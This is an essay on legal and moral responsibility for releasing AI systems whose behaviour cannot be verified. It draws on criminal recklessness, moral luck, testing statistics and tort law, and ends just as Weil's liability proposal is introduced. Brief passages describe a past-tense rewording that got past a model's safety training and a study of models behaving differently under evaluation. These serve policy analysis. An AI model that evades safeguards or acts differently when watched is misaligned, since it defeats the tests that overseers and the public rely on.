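# Responsibility for deploying a system that cannot be verified, whether or not harm follows

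## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An unverifiable system is a technology that people put into use before anyone can show how it will behave. Ethicists and lawyers dispute whether blame and legal penalties should attach to the decision to deploy such a system or only to any harm that follows. The question has long applied to weapons, drugs and dangerous industries. It is now pressing for AI models, because a developer can test a model at length before release and still be unable to rule out dangerous behaviour.

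Suppose two firms, North and South, release the same AI system. Each has run the same 1,000 tests and seen no failure, but knows that the tests cannot show what the system will do among millions of users. North's release goes well. South's copy receives an unusual sequence of requests and shuts down a regional hospital network, and patients die as a result. The firms made the same choice on the same evidence and differ only in what happened afterwards. Whether both firms deserve a penalty or only South does depends on whether the penalty is for the release or for the deaths.

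"Deployment" here means using a system, or making it available to others, where it can affect people outside the test setting. A system is "unverifiable" if available methods cannot show, to the standard the stakes require, that it will stay within stated limits.

Culpability also differs from liability. Culpability is blameworthiness for a choice, given what the person knew or should have known. Liability is the legal consequence, such as damages, a fine or prison. A chemical company that took every reasonable precaution may still have to compensate the neighbours after a leak, which makes it liable without being culpable. North may be liable for nothing, because nobody has an injury to sue over, and still be just as culpable as South. That depends on whether bad luck can itself add to blame, which is the dispute over "moral luck".

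The form of culpability that matters most here is recklessness. The *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on, defines it as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", where doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. A negligent person, under the same code, runs the same sort of risk without noticing it, when they should have noticed. (Civil courts use a looser idea of negligence, roughly a failure to take reasonable care.)

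A firm that has written down that its tests cannot rule out a catastrophe will struggle to plead that it was unaware of any risk. But recklessness requires more than awareness. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state code modelled on this one, uses the example of a surgeon to show that taking even a substantial risk is not reckless if the person has a proper purpose. North and South might make the same argument about a system that they expect to save lives. It is harder to decide whether the risk is "substantial". Neither firm knows how big the risk is, and knowing that nobody has measured a risk is not obviously the same as knowing that it is substantial. The code ties the judgement to the "nature and degree" of the risk, so one could argue that even a small chance of mass death qualifies. But it doesn't settle what to do when nobody can say whether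 the chance is small.

### Four kinds of rule

Whether responsibility starts with deployment or with harm is independent of whether it requires fault. In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2003) considers the two distinctions together, and familiar legal rules fit each of the four combinations.

| | Fault needed | No fault needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
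| **Harm triggers responsibility** | Negligence: South pays if it was careless. North owes nothing. | Strict liability in tort: South pays however careful it was. North owes nothing. |
| **Deployment triggers responsibility** | Reckless endangerment: both firms are guilty, or neither is. | Operating without a licence: both firms are guilty if neither had one. |

The top row will be familiar from ordinary accident law ("tort" is the civil law of injuries). Reckless endangerment is less familiar. Pennsylvania's statute *Recklessly endangering another person* makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly do something that "places or may place" someone else in danger of death or serious injury. The prosecutor does not have to show that anyone was hurt.

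The offence of operating without a licence requires neither an injury nor a guilty mind, so an unlicensed driver commits it even on a safe trip. Criminal lawyers tend to distrust such offences, and the *Model Penal Code* limits what it calls "absolute liability" to minor violations and to statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. Such a conviction normally counts only as a violation, which carries a fine but no prison.

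Strict liability does not solve the problem of the two firms. It spares the victims from proving that anyone was careless, which moves the rule from the left column to the right. But the rule stays in the top row, because a claim still cannot begin until someone suffers harm, and North still owes nothing. So a person can favour or oppose strict liability for AI developers without taking a position on whether the release itself was wrong.

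The best defense of harm-triggered rules is that they influence a firm's decision before any harm occurs. On Shavell's analysis, a firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will go ahead only if its expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. North would have had to weigh the same possible damages as South before release, even though only South ended up owing them.

The reply depends on the firm being able to pay. Shavell gives the example of an act with a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of harm. Liability imposed only after harm occurs gives the right incentive only if the person has $1,000 to lose. Charging for the act itself, at the expected harm of $100, gives the right incentive to anyone with $100. If a disaster would cost more than the whole firm is worth, the threat of damages afterwards is too weak.

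Charging for the act is also difficult, because an authority has to know the 10 percent probability of harm before it can set the $100 charge. Nobody knows that probability for an unverifiable system, whereas a court that waits for the accident can measure the damage. The firm doesn't know the probability either, so its own weighing of benefit against expected harm is partly guesswork.

Licensing avoids some of this problem. An inspector only has to check whether a firm has a licence, though someone must still judge the risk when deciding whether to grant it. Shavell notes that safety, environmental and many financial regulations typically penalise acts that create a risk, whether or not harm follows, so a rule triggered by deployment would not be unusual.

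### Who has to prove what

A third question is who bears the burden of proof. A law can forbid release until the firm shows that its system is safe enough, or allow release until a regulator shows that it is too dangerous. For a well-understood product the choice may not matter much, because the evidence will eventually show whether the product is safe enough. For an unverifiable system neither side can prove its case, so whoever bears the burden loses. North and South both stay off the market under the first law and both go ahead under the second.

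In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that developers of the most capable models should carry the burden of proof. Their main reason is that a test can demonstrate that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. They also doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise for reliable evaluations, and note that developers already know their own systems. The developer would submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the risks stay within acceptable limits, supported by evidence and falsifiable claims, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do.

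The obvious objection is that a demand nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and a ban forfeits whatever good the system would have done. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a safety case is easier to make for a system with limited capabilities, so the burden would fall mostly on the systems that could do the most damage. That doesn't help a firm whose system is very capable but happens to be harmless. Whether it is acceptable to block such a system depends on how bad the alternative is, so people who disagree about the size of AI risk will disagree about this too.

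The paper also calls for developers to be held responsible for harms that foreseeably arise from deploying powerful systems "whose behavior they cannot predict". The fault is in the decision to deploy, but developers are held responsible only if harm follows, so this proposal belongs with negligence in the top left of the grid.

The burden of proof also affects which deployment-triggered rule could work. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears that burden, so to convict North of reckless endangerment it would have to prove that the risk was substantial, even though nobody has measured it. A licensing law can avoid this difficulty by putting the burden on the applicant.

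### What "unverifiable" can mean

Sometimes a system is called unverifiable only because nobody has tested it yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a rule for when to stop testing. After each trial, they update an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a new kind of failure, and they can stop once the bound falls below a limit they have chosen. (The statistics come from estimating how likely it is that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to an unrecorded species.) The bound gets small but never reaches zero, and it covers only new kinds of failure, so developers have to deal with known ones separately. A firm that could have done this sort of testing but skipped it was careless in the ordinary way.

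A system may instead be untestable with present methods. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this limit for tests that give a model a fixed set of prompts and count the harmful answers. The calculation compares two hypotheses, a "bad" harm rate and an acceptable rate half as large. If the bad rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent prompts without a single harmful answer will not double the odds in favour of the acceptable rate.

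Better methods can move the limit. Kaur imagines a skilled attack that would succeed against nine in ten unsafe models and one in ten safe ones. One failed attempt would then provide as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. So whether a system is "untestable" depends on the methods available at the time. A firm that releases such a system has not skipped any test, and if it is at fault, it is for going ahead when it could have waited.

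The third possibility is that the system is unpredictable by nature, meaning that nobody can predict what it will do or even put limits on the odds. A roulette wheel is random but not unpredictable in this sense, because the casino knows the long-run odds very precisely and can verify everything it needs to. A system may be unpredictable, for instance, because its behaviour depends on what attackers will invent after the release. Some of these inventions are very simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. Developers can now test for that trick, but not for the ones nobody has thought of. To the extent that a system is unpredictable in this sense, waiting for better tests won't help, and the remaining options are to restrict where it operates, accept the risk or forbid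 it.

### What 1,000 clean trials show

North and South each saw no failures in 1,000 tests. If a system fails at a true rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any failure rate above 3/n would produce a record with no failures less than one time in twenty, so statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. This standard method is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

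The bound for 1,000 trials is 0.3 percent, or one failure in about 333 uses. If the system then handles a million requests, about 3,000 failures would be consistent with its perfect test record. A firm would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

Whether 0.3 percent is good enough depends on what a failure does. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That regulator should want evidence strong enough to shift the odds a hundredfold. If an unsafe model does harm once in 100 uses and a safe one half as often, 915 clean prompts are enough. If an unsafe model does harm only once in 10,000 uses, the regulator needs 92,097. North and South have enough evidence for the first case and about a ninetieth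 of what they need for the second.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't. If the 1,000 prompts were 40 families of 25 rewordings, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be equivalent to fewer than 300 independent trials by Kaur's rough correction. The bound would then rise to about 1 percent.

The rule also needs two assumptions. One is that test conditions match conditions of use. If South's testers never sampled anything like the requests that brought down the hospitals, their clean record is not evidence of how the system handles those requests. Kaur points out that a type of input can be extremely rare in the tests and almost universal in use, so no number of clean trials puts an upper bound on the failure rate that users will meet.

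The other assumption is that the system behaves the same way when someone is testing it. This is safe enough for a valve, but an AI model can sometimes recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they examined behaved differently in safety tests than in comparable real use. The models did worse in the tests, which is the reassuring direction. If they had done better in the tests, the bound would be worthless, since a model that behaved well only under test could pass all 1,000 trials and any number of further ones.

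## Two equally reckless drivers: does harm add to blame?

North and South released the same system on the same evidence, but only South's release killed anyone. Philosophers have argued over cases like this since 1976, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published a pair of papers titled "Moral Luck". In the later version of his paper, *Moral Luck* (1979), Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs out in front of him and the bad brakes contribute to the child's death, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child runs out, he has little to reproach himself for. He is equally careless either way, and he can't control where children run. The puzzle is usually told with two drivers who skip the same check, one of whom kills someone. Nagel also describes a worse driver, who has drunk too much and swerves onto the sidewalk. That driver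 probably faces a manslaughter charge if someone is walking there, and a far less serious charge if nobody is.

The puzzle comes from a principle that most people find intuitive, that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control. People rely on it whenever they excuse someone who was pushed, or who could not have known. Nagel argues that the principle applies to more than results, because the driver did not choose his temperament, his circumstances, or the earlier causes that shaped his choices either. Nagel thinks that if we set aside everything luck contributed, nothing remains to blame. He offers no solution and suspects that, in a sense, there isn't one.

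### Blame for the choice alone

One response is to apply the principle only to results. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009) defend this position for the criminal law in *Only Culpability, Not Resulting Harm, Affects Desert*, a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*. On their theory, people deserve blame for showing too little concern for others, which they do by knowingly risking harm to others without a good enough reason. A driver who takes a blind bend too fast has shown all her disregard by the time she turns the wheel, whether or not a car is coming the other way. On this view, as Simons explains in *Retributivism Refined*, a review of the book, a driver who finds the lane empty or just misses an oncoming car should get the same punishment as one who kills everybody in it.

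This raises Nagel's question of why luck should matter less when it affects the choice itself. Nagel cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's point that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision as surely as something can deflect a bullet. Alexander and colleagues reply that the two sorts of luck differ in principle. Walen, another reviewer, puts their reply in Kantian terms, saying that normal adults control their choices whatever has influenced them, but lose that kind of control over the results once they have unleashed a risk. Someone who doubts free will won't accept that adults control their choices in this way, but that doubt would be a reason to blame neither North nor South, so it doesn't support blaming South more.

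Michael Zimmerman, in "Taking Luck Seriously" (2002), explains why South can still seem to have more to answer for. He distinguishes how much blame a person deserves from how many things the person is to blame for. South is to blame for a release and several deaths, and North only for a release, but on Zimmerman's view South is no more blameworthy than North.

If blame depends on the actor's choice, we need to identify which choice. In another chapter, *The Locus of Culpability*, Alexander and colleagues place the blame at the act that unleashes an unjustifiable risk over which the actor no longer has complete control. On this view, a developer who trained a dangerous model in a sealed laboratory would not be culpable until it published the model as a file that anyone can download, because it could not then take the model back. A firm that runs the model on its own servers could argue that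 it is still in control because it can switch the model off. But that argument depends on how quickly the firm can react. South's off switch would not prevent the harm if the hospital network went down before anyone at the firm noticed.

### Why results might matter

Michael Moore argues in *Placing Blame* that harm does add to blame. A driver who has killed a child feels far worse than one who braked in time, and most people would think less of him if he didn't. Moore takes such reactions as evidence about what people deserve. He also responds to the argument that drivers don't control whether their recklessness causes harm. If controlling something meant controlling every factor it depends on, he argues, nobody would control their choices either. In the ordinary sense, a driver with bad brakes does control whether he hits the child, since he could have had them checked and no freak event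 intervened.

The appeal to guilt seems the weaker of the two arguments. In a passage that Nagel quotes, Adam Smith observed that people accept in the abstract that consequences shouldn't count but let them count in almost every particular case. We would expect this if results do matter, but also if people find it hard to ignore a child's death. The argument about control is better, but it only removes an objection to blaming South more, and one can accept it without drawing Moore's conclusion. According to *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, the legal theorist Andrew Simester rejects the usual argument from control and still holds that a bad outcome should change the label of the crime but not the severity of the punishment.

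Antony Duff takes a position in between. Duff, in *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, distinguishes attacks from endangerment. A gunman who misses has failed at what he was trying to do. A careless driver who misses has not failed at anything, and can be relieved without any change of heart. Duff thinks the driver who kills has done something worse than the one who doesn't, and that the law should mark the difference. But a court should presume that she was appalled as soon as she realised what she had done, so the sentence only has to confirm a distress she already feels. A modest increase is enough for that. When Duff wrote, English law provided a fine for careless driving and up to five years in prison for causing death by it, which he thought far too wide a gap. (It is unclear how this would apply to South. A company can't be appalled, although its directors can.)

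None of these writers acquits the lucky driver. Moore thinks the culpable choice deserves some punishment by itself, and Duff says someone whose dangerous driving hurts nobody has still committed a wrong. So the disagreement over moral luck is mostly about how much extra blame South deserves. Whether North deserves any blame depends on whether the release was reckless.

In some decisions made under uncertainty, the outcome might determine whether the decision is judged good or bad. One of Nagel's examples is launching a revolution, where success would make the leaders heroes and failure would leave them responsible for pointless suffering. A firm that releases an untested system in the hope of curing diseases might say that its decision is of the same kind, and that a fair judgement has to wait for the outcome.

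Nagel gives two reasons for resisting this. The first is that some acts are so risky that no result could make them all right. The second is a reply to Williams's example of a painter, modelled on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art. Williams thought success would determine how the painter later felt about his decision. Nagel replies that this does not show that success would justify him to others. The firm has the same problem, since its own satisfaction with the outcome may not matter to the people it put in danger.

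### Punishment as a lottery

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis looks for a way to defend basing punishment on results without supposing that results add to guilt. He imagines two would-be murderers, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. Dee hits and Dum misses. They are equally wicked and equally dangerous, yet the law punishes Dee far more harshly.

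Suppose the law instead sentenced everyone guilty of such an attempt to draw straws, and executed anyone who drew a short one. The odds match the danger, so a man who gave his victim an 80 percent chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones. Lewis then changes the scheme one step at a time and asks whether any step makes it less just. An official could draw the straws before the trial, first in secret and then openly. Winners could serve a short prison term, so that people still take the trial seriously. A re-enactment of the crime on a stand-in victim could replace the straws, since it would reproduce the odds. Finally, the original crime could serve as its own re-enactment, so the criminal loses the draw if his victim died. This last scheme is the law we already have. Under it, Dee and Dum receive the same sentence, a place in a lottery, which Dee loses.

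Lewis was not convinced that this is just. "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not," he wrote.

He was writing about people who try to kill, but he describes the heart of their crime as knowingly and wrongfully subjecting someone to a risk of death, and a reckless firm does that too. Letting the crime serve as its own lottery is especially attractive for an unverifiable system, because a court doesn't have to work out how large the risk was, as it would with straws. If the law punishes South and spares North, each firm has faced a chance of punishment equal to the chance of disaster, whatever that chance was.

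Expected punishment no longer matches expected harm when one disaster can kill many people. Suppose a manager creates a 1-in-1,000 chance that 100,000 people will all die together. The expected death toll is 100, but the manager faces only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a single maximum sentence.

### Can a risk wrong someone it never hurts?

If North did wrong, it is not obvious whom it wronged, since its users came to no harm. Lewis assumes in a footnote that people have a right not to be endangered as well as a right not to be harmed, so Dum violated only the first of his victim's rights and Dee violated both. Other writers have tried to explain why anyone should have a right not to be endangered.

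Claire Finkelstein argues in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that exposure to risk is itself a harm. She counts safety as part of a person's well-being, so someone in danger is worse off even if nothing comes of it. John Oberdiek argues that the person loses some freedom to choose. Someone who lays traps across a field closes off some of a walker's safe routes, even if the walker misses every trap.

Stephen Perry objects that a walker who misses every trap has lost nothing that matters to him. Perry thinks probabilities are usually either frequencies in a group or measures of what somebody knows. If a patient's 1-in-1,000 risk of death is a frequency, she belongs to a group of similar patients of whom about one in a thousand will die. If she survives, the figure describes the group and not anything that happened to her. If the figure only measures an observer's ignorance, it is hard to see how that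 ignorance makes her life worse.

Perry's objection seems to defeat the claim that every risk is a harm, and it is especially hard to answer for unverifiable systems, where nobody can cite a frequency. Oberdiek's version holds up better because it doesn't need the walker to be worse off in any way he would notice. But if the walker was never going to take the route he lost, he might fairly ask how losing it harmed him.

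Any right against risk also has to allow ordinary activities, a difficulty that Judith Jarvis Thomson raised in "Imposing Risks" (1986). Lighting a gas stove gives the neighbours a minute chance of dying in an explosion, but nobody thinks the cook needs their permission. If the right covered only high risks, it might allow someone to impose a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

Sven Ove Hansson proposes a different limit. In his view, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Motorists endanger each other, and in return each gets to use the roads. North's customers may have made a similar exchange. A patient who has never heard of North benefits only if North's system makes the hospital run better, and someone with no connection to any customer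 may not benefit at all.

### Crimes in which nobody gets hurt

Legislatures have made reckless endangerment a crime without settling this question. Section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code* defines the same offence as Pennsylvania's statute, including the words "places or may place". Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, explain what "may place" adds. Suppose someone drives round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If a car is coming, the driver endangers the people in it. If the road is empty, nobody is in danger, but the driver still took the chance that somebody would be. The driver is guilty under section 211.2 in either case, so a prosecutor doesn't need to identify anyone who was endangered or show, against Perry, that endangerment is itself a harm.

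The outcome still affects the sentence a great deal. Reckless endangerment, under section 211.2 of the code, carries at most a year in prison, while recklessly causing a death is manslaughter and carries up to ten. English law has no general offence of reckless endangerment. Duff explains in *Criminalizing Endangerment* that it punishes only particular ways of endangering people, such as dangerous driving.

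Drink-driving laws go further and criminalise some people who drive safely. English law makes it an offence to drive while unfit through drink, and a separate offence to drive with more than a fixed amount of alcohol in the body. Duff and Marshall imagine a driver who has taken tests and knows that a few drinks do not impair her. If those drinks put her over the limit, she is guilty of the second offence, even though she endangers nobody and takes no unreasonable risk of doing so.

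They defend convicting her in two steps. First, the state has good reason to set a fixed limit, because it prevents more deaths than a general instruction to drive safely. An exception for people who can hold their drink would not work, because too many drivers would wrongly believe it covered them. Second, once the state has a reasonable rule in place, citizens ought to obey it, so she does wrong by breaking it. This wrong is quite different from that of the man on the blind corner. Some people object to such laws, and Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law*, observes that their defenders rely mainly on the argument that individuals judge their own cases badly.

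### Three firms that face an unknown risk

In all these examples, somebody knows roughly how dangerous the conduct is, because people have long experience of driving drunk or with worn brakes. They may have no such experience with an unverifiable system, and it matters why they don't know the danger. Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each release a powerful AI system. Ash has estimated a 1 percent chance of disaster. Birch could have run tests to get an estimate, but skipped them to save time. Cedar ran every available test, but none covers the failure that worries it, so it has no estimate either.

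Ash is the easiest to judge because it knows about the risk. The remaining questions are whether 1 percent is substantial and whether the benefits justify it. If a disaster would kill 1,000 people, the release would kill ten on average. A system that will probably save hundreds of lives might justify that, but one that writes slightly better advertisements would not. Ash's written estimate is also the prosecution's best evidence against it, so if Birch and Cedar escape blame because they have no estimate, other firms will learn not to make one.

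Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) deals with people like Birch. Smith's example is a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He would have known better if he had read his medical journal. Smith separates the earlier failure to read, which she calls the "benighting act", from the later treatment. The doctor is to blame for not reading. But when he sets the oxygen level, he means well and doesn't suspect that anything is wrong, so it is hard to find further fault in the treatment itself. Whether the injury adds to his blame is the same question as the one about the brakes, because he took a chance by not reading and it turned out badly. Some criminal lawyers reason similarly. Garvey, in *What's Wrong with Involuntary Manslaughter?*, describes a theory on which the state may punish someone for unknowingly creating a deadly risk only if the ignorance resulted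 from an earlier culpable choice.

On that theory, Birch's fault lies in skipping the tests. But Birch looks worse than the doctor, because the doctor didn't realise he was missing anything, whereas Birch knows when it releases the system that it hasn't tested it. In an earlier article, *Opaque Recklessness* (2001), Ferzan discusses people who know that what they are doing is "risky" without thinking through why. The law may not cover them, but she argues that they deserve punishment because knowing that much was enough to let them stop.

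This doesn't cover the case where Birch's managers sincerely believed that the system was safe and thought the tests a formality. By the usual test of awareness, which Greenberg questions in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, those managers would be negligent, not reckless. *Crime and Culpability* makes blame depend on the risk that people believe they are imposing, so on its theory the release would not be culpable at all. That is hard to accept when the managers had the tests available and skipped them. It is a reason to prefer Smith's approach, which at least finds fault in that decision.

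Cedar has no earlier failure to which blame could be traced. Lewis's discussion of what "amount of risk" means helps show how Cedar differs from Birch. The phrase might refer to the objective chance of harm, the person's own estimate, a reasonable estimate given what the person knew, or the estimate of an observer with the best instruments available. Such an observer would know more about Birch's system than Birch does, which is Birch's fault, but would know no more about Cedar's system than Cedar does.

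There is still a case for calling Cedar reckless, because it knows it is going round a blind corner. Not knowing the chance of a disaster doesn't make that chance small. Suppose Cedar thinks the chance is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent. The average is 5 percent, five times the chance Ash faced. If Cedar has any view about the possibilities, it has an estimate, even if no one there has written it down.

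But the driver on the corner knows from experience that roads have cars on them. Cedar may have no comparable experience, in which case the figures of zero and 10 percent are made up. *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (Simons 2014) describes recklessness as requiring a belief that the risk is substantial, and Cedar believes only that it might be. Almost anyone who tries something new with serious stakes believes the same, and if that were enough for recklessness, the surgeons who performed the first heart transplants would have been reckless no matter how carefully they prepared.

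It helps to separate two questions that American criminal statutes usually combine, according to *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard*: whether the risk was of a kind that the law forbids, and whether the person's disregard of it was bad enough to deserve a conviction. Cedar's managers might not care at all who gets hurt, which would largely answer the second question but leave the first open. Johnson reports in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* that courts routinely say the answer to the first depends partly on the objective probability of harm, and nobody can supply that probability for Cedar's system. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that probability cannot account for most offences modelled on section 211.2, so its absence may not defeat a prosecution. The prosecutor would still need some other way to show that the risk was substantial.

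Evidence of danger could fill that gap even if it doesn't amount to an estimate. Similar systems may have come close to causing a disaster, or Cedar's engineers may have described a specific way in which this one could. The worse the possible disaster, the less evidence of this kind a court should need. If Cedar has such evidence and releases the system anyway, even though it would lose little by waiting a year, the release can fairly be called reckless. If Cedar knows only that it cannot rule out a disaster, the release isn't reckless, although it might still be a bad decision.

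A legislature could avoid the problem by copying the drink-driving limit. It could forbid the release of any system that has not met a fixed standard and punish the breach, without anyone having to show that Cedar was reckless. But the case for an alcohol limit is stronger. Governments can set one from long records of crashes, and drivers tend to misjudge whether they are fit to drive, whereas the legislature may know no more about Cedar's system than Cedar does. Duff and Marshall also consider exempting drivers who pass a test showing that they can drive safely above the limit. Cedar could not earn an exemption this way, because no such test exists for its system.

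## Strict liability for dangerous activities: no fault needed, but harm is

Cedar, the developer that ran every available test before releasing its system, may have done nothing reckless. Its system could still injure someone, and the victim would want to know whether Cedar has to pay. For some very dangerous activities, courts in English-speaking countries have made defendants pay since the nineteenth century, however careful they were. (Strict-liability offences, such as driving without a licence, are a different thing, since they need no victim.)

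The rule comes from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*. John Rylands hired competent contractors to build a reservoir for his mill in Lancashire. They came across old mine shafts on the site and did not seal them properly. In December 1860 the water burst through the shafts and flooded a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. Rylands did not know about the shafts, and nobody showed that he had been careless, but he still had to pay. Mr Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that anyone who brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his peril. The House of Lords agreed in 1868, though Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, and judges have argued about what that term means ever since.

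If the shafts had held, Fletcher would have had no damage to sue over, even though the reservoir would have been just as dangerous. English judges have also kept the rule narrow. In *Read v J Lyons* (1947), a shell blew up inside a munitions factory and injured a government inspector, who lost her case because nothing had escaped from the premises.

American courts gradually adopted a broader version. The American Law Institute publishes "Restatements" that summarise the case law, and many state courts follow them. Under section 519 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a person who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" is liable for the harm it causes even after taking the utmost care. Blasting in a city is the standard example. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts weigh six factors listed in section 520. They consider how high the risk is, how great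 the harm is likely to be, and whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. They also consider whether the activity is common, whether it is inappropriate to the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010) cuts the six factors to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

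Judge Richard Posner explained why reasonable care matters in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990). A toxic chemical had leaked from a rail car near Chicago, and the railroad wanted the manufacturer that shipped it to pay for the clean-up without proof of carelessness. Posner rejected strict liability because such chemicals don't leak from well-maintained cars, so negligence law could deal with the problem. Strict liability is for accidents that care cannot prevent and that can be reduced only by moving the activity elsewhere or doing less of it.

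That reasoning helps someone suing Cedar, since Cedar had already taken every available precaution except holding the system back. The claim is doubtful in other respects. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think releasing frontier AI models could conceivably count as abnormally dangerous, because only a few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But they warn that courts rarely add to the list of such activities. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

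The *Restatement (Third)* drops social usefulness from the test, but common usage could be a bigger obstacle there. Its commentary treats electric wires and gas mains as common even where a single company runs them, because they reach most people's homes. A court could say the same of an AI model with hundreds of millions of users. The claimant also has to show that the risk was highly significant, and the evidence for that has the same gap that made it hard to call Cedar reckless. Once an accident has happened, it provides some of the missing evidence.

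### Why North owes nothing

North's users might reasonably resent having been put in danger, but they would almost certainly get no damages for it.

American courts can be strict about requiring harm, even when the defendant admits fault. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v Buckley* (1997), Michael Buckley had worked for three years in asbestos dust under Grand Central Terminal in New York. He had no symptoms, though his experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos disease at between 1 and 5 percent. The railroad admitted negligence, but the Supreme Court held that, under the federal statute for injured railroad workers, he could not recover for his distress or get a lump sum for future check-ups. The judges worried that a very large number of people have been exposed to something harmful, and that paying all of them could leave less for those who fall ill.

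A legislature can't simply create a right to sue in federal court for the risk. In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court allowed only those people to claim damages for the flag. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that somebody would see it, but the Court held that a risk that never materialised was not enough by itself.

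Some states do make defendants pay for medical monitoring after exposure to a proven hazard. Judges can also forbid an activity before it hurts anyone, but the person asking for the order normally has to show that harm is likely, and often that it is imminent. Nobody could show that about North's system. So any penalty North faces for the release itself will probably have to come from a regulator or a prosecutor.

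### Lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell asked when the threat of a lawsuit controls risk better than safety rules set in advance. He found that this depends on what firms and regulators each know about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether they are likely to be sued, and what each approach costs to run.

Firms usually know better than officials what their activities are worth and what it would cost to make them safer. This favours liability, because a firm that must pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check the safe firms too. Regulation does better when firms could not pay for the harm they might cause, or when they would probably escape a lawsuit, perhaps because the harm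 is spread thinly over many people, shows up years later or is hard to trace. Shavell concluded that most risks call for a mix of liability and regulation.

Ordinary AI accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, mostly favour liability over regulation, because the victim knows what happened and the developer can afford to pay. For a catastrophe, the ability to pay matters most, and it favours regulation because the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. It is less clear which approach the difference in knowledge favours, since developers know their systems better than officials do but may not know how an unverifiable system will fail. Bengio and colleagues argued that because developers know more, they should have to prove safety before release, while others would let them decide for themselves and pay for their mistakes.

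### Disasters too big to pay for

Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. If the firm can pay at most $10 billion, its expected liability is only $10 million. A $20 million safeguard that removed the risk completely would prevent five times its cost in expected harm, but the firm would save money by not buying it.

Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". In the Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much bigger the disaster gets. A $1 trillion disaster would cost this firm no more than a $100 billion one.

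Insurance raises the amount a firm can pay, but only up to a limit. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil estimates that current policies top out at around $10 billion. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculates that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. If a disaster destroyed the legal system or killed everyone, nobody could sue.

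### Weil's proposal for AI

Weil wants strict liability for harm from advanced AI systems, with punitive damages on top to cover the disasters that nobody could pay for.

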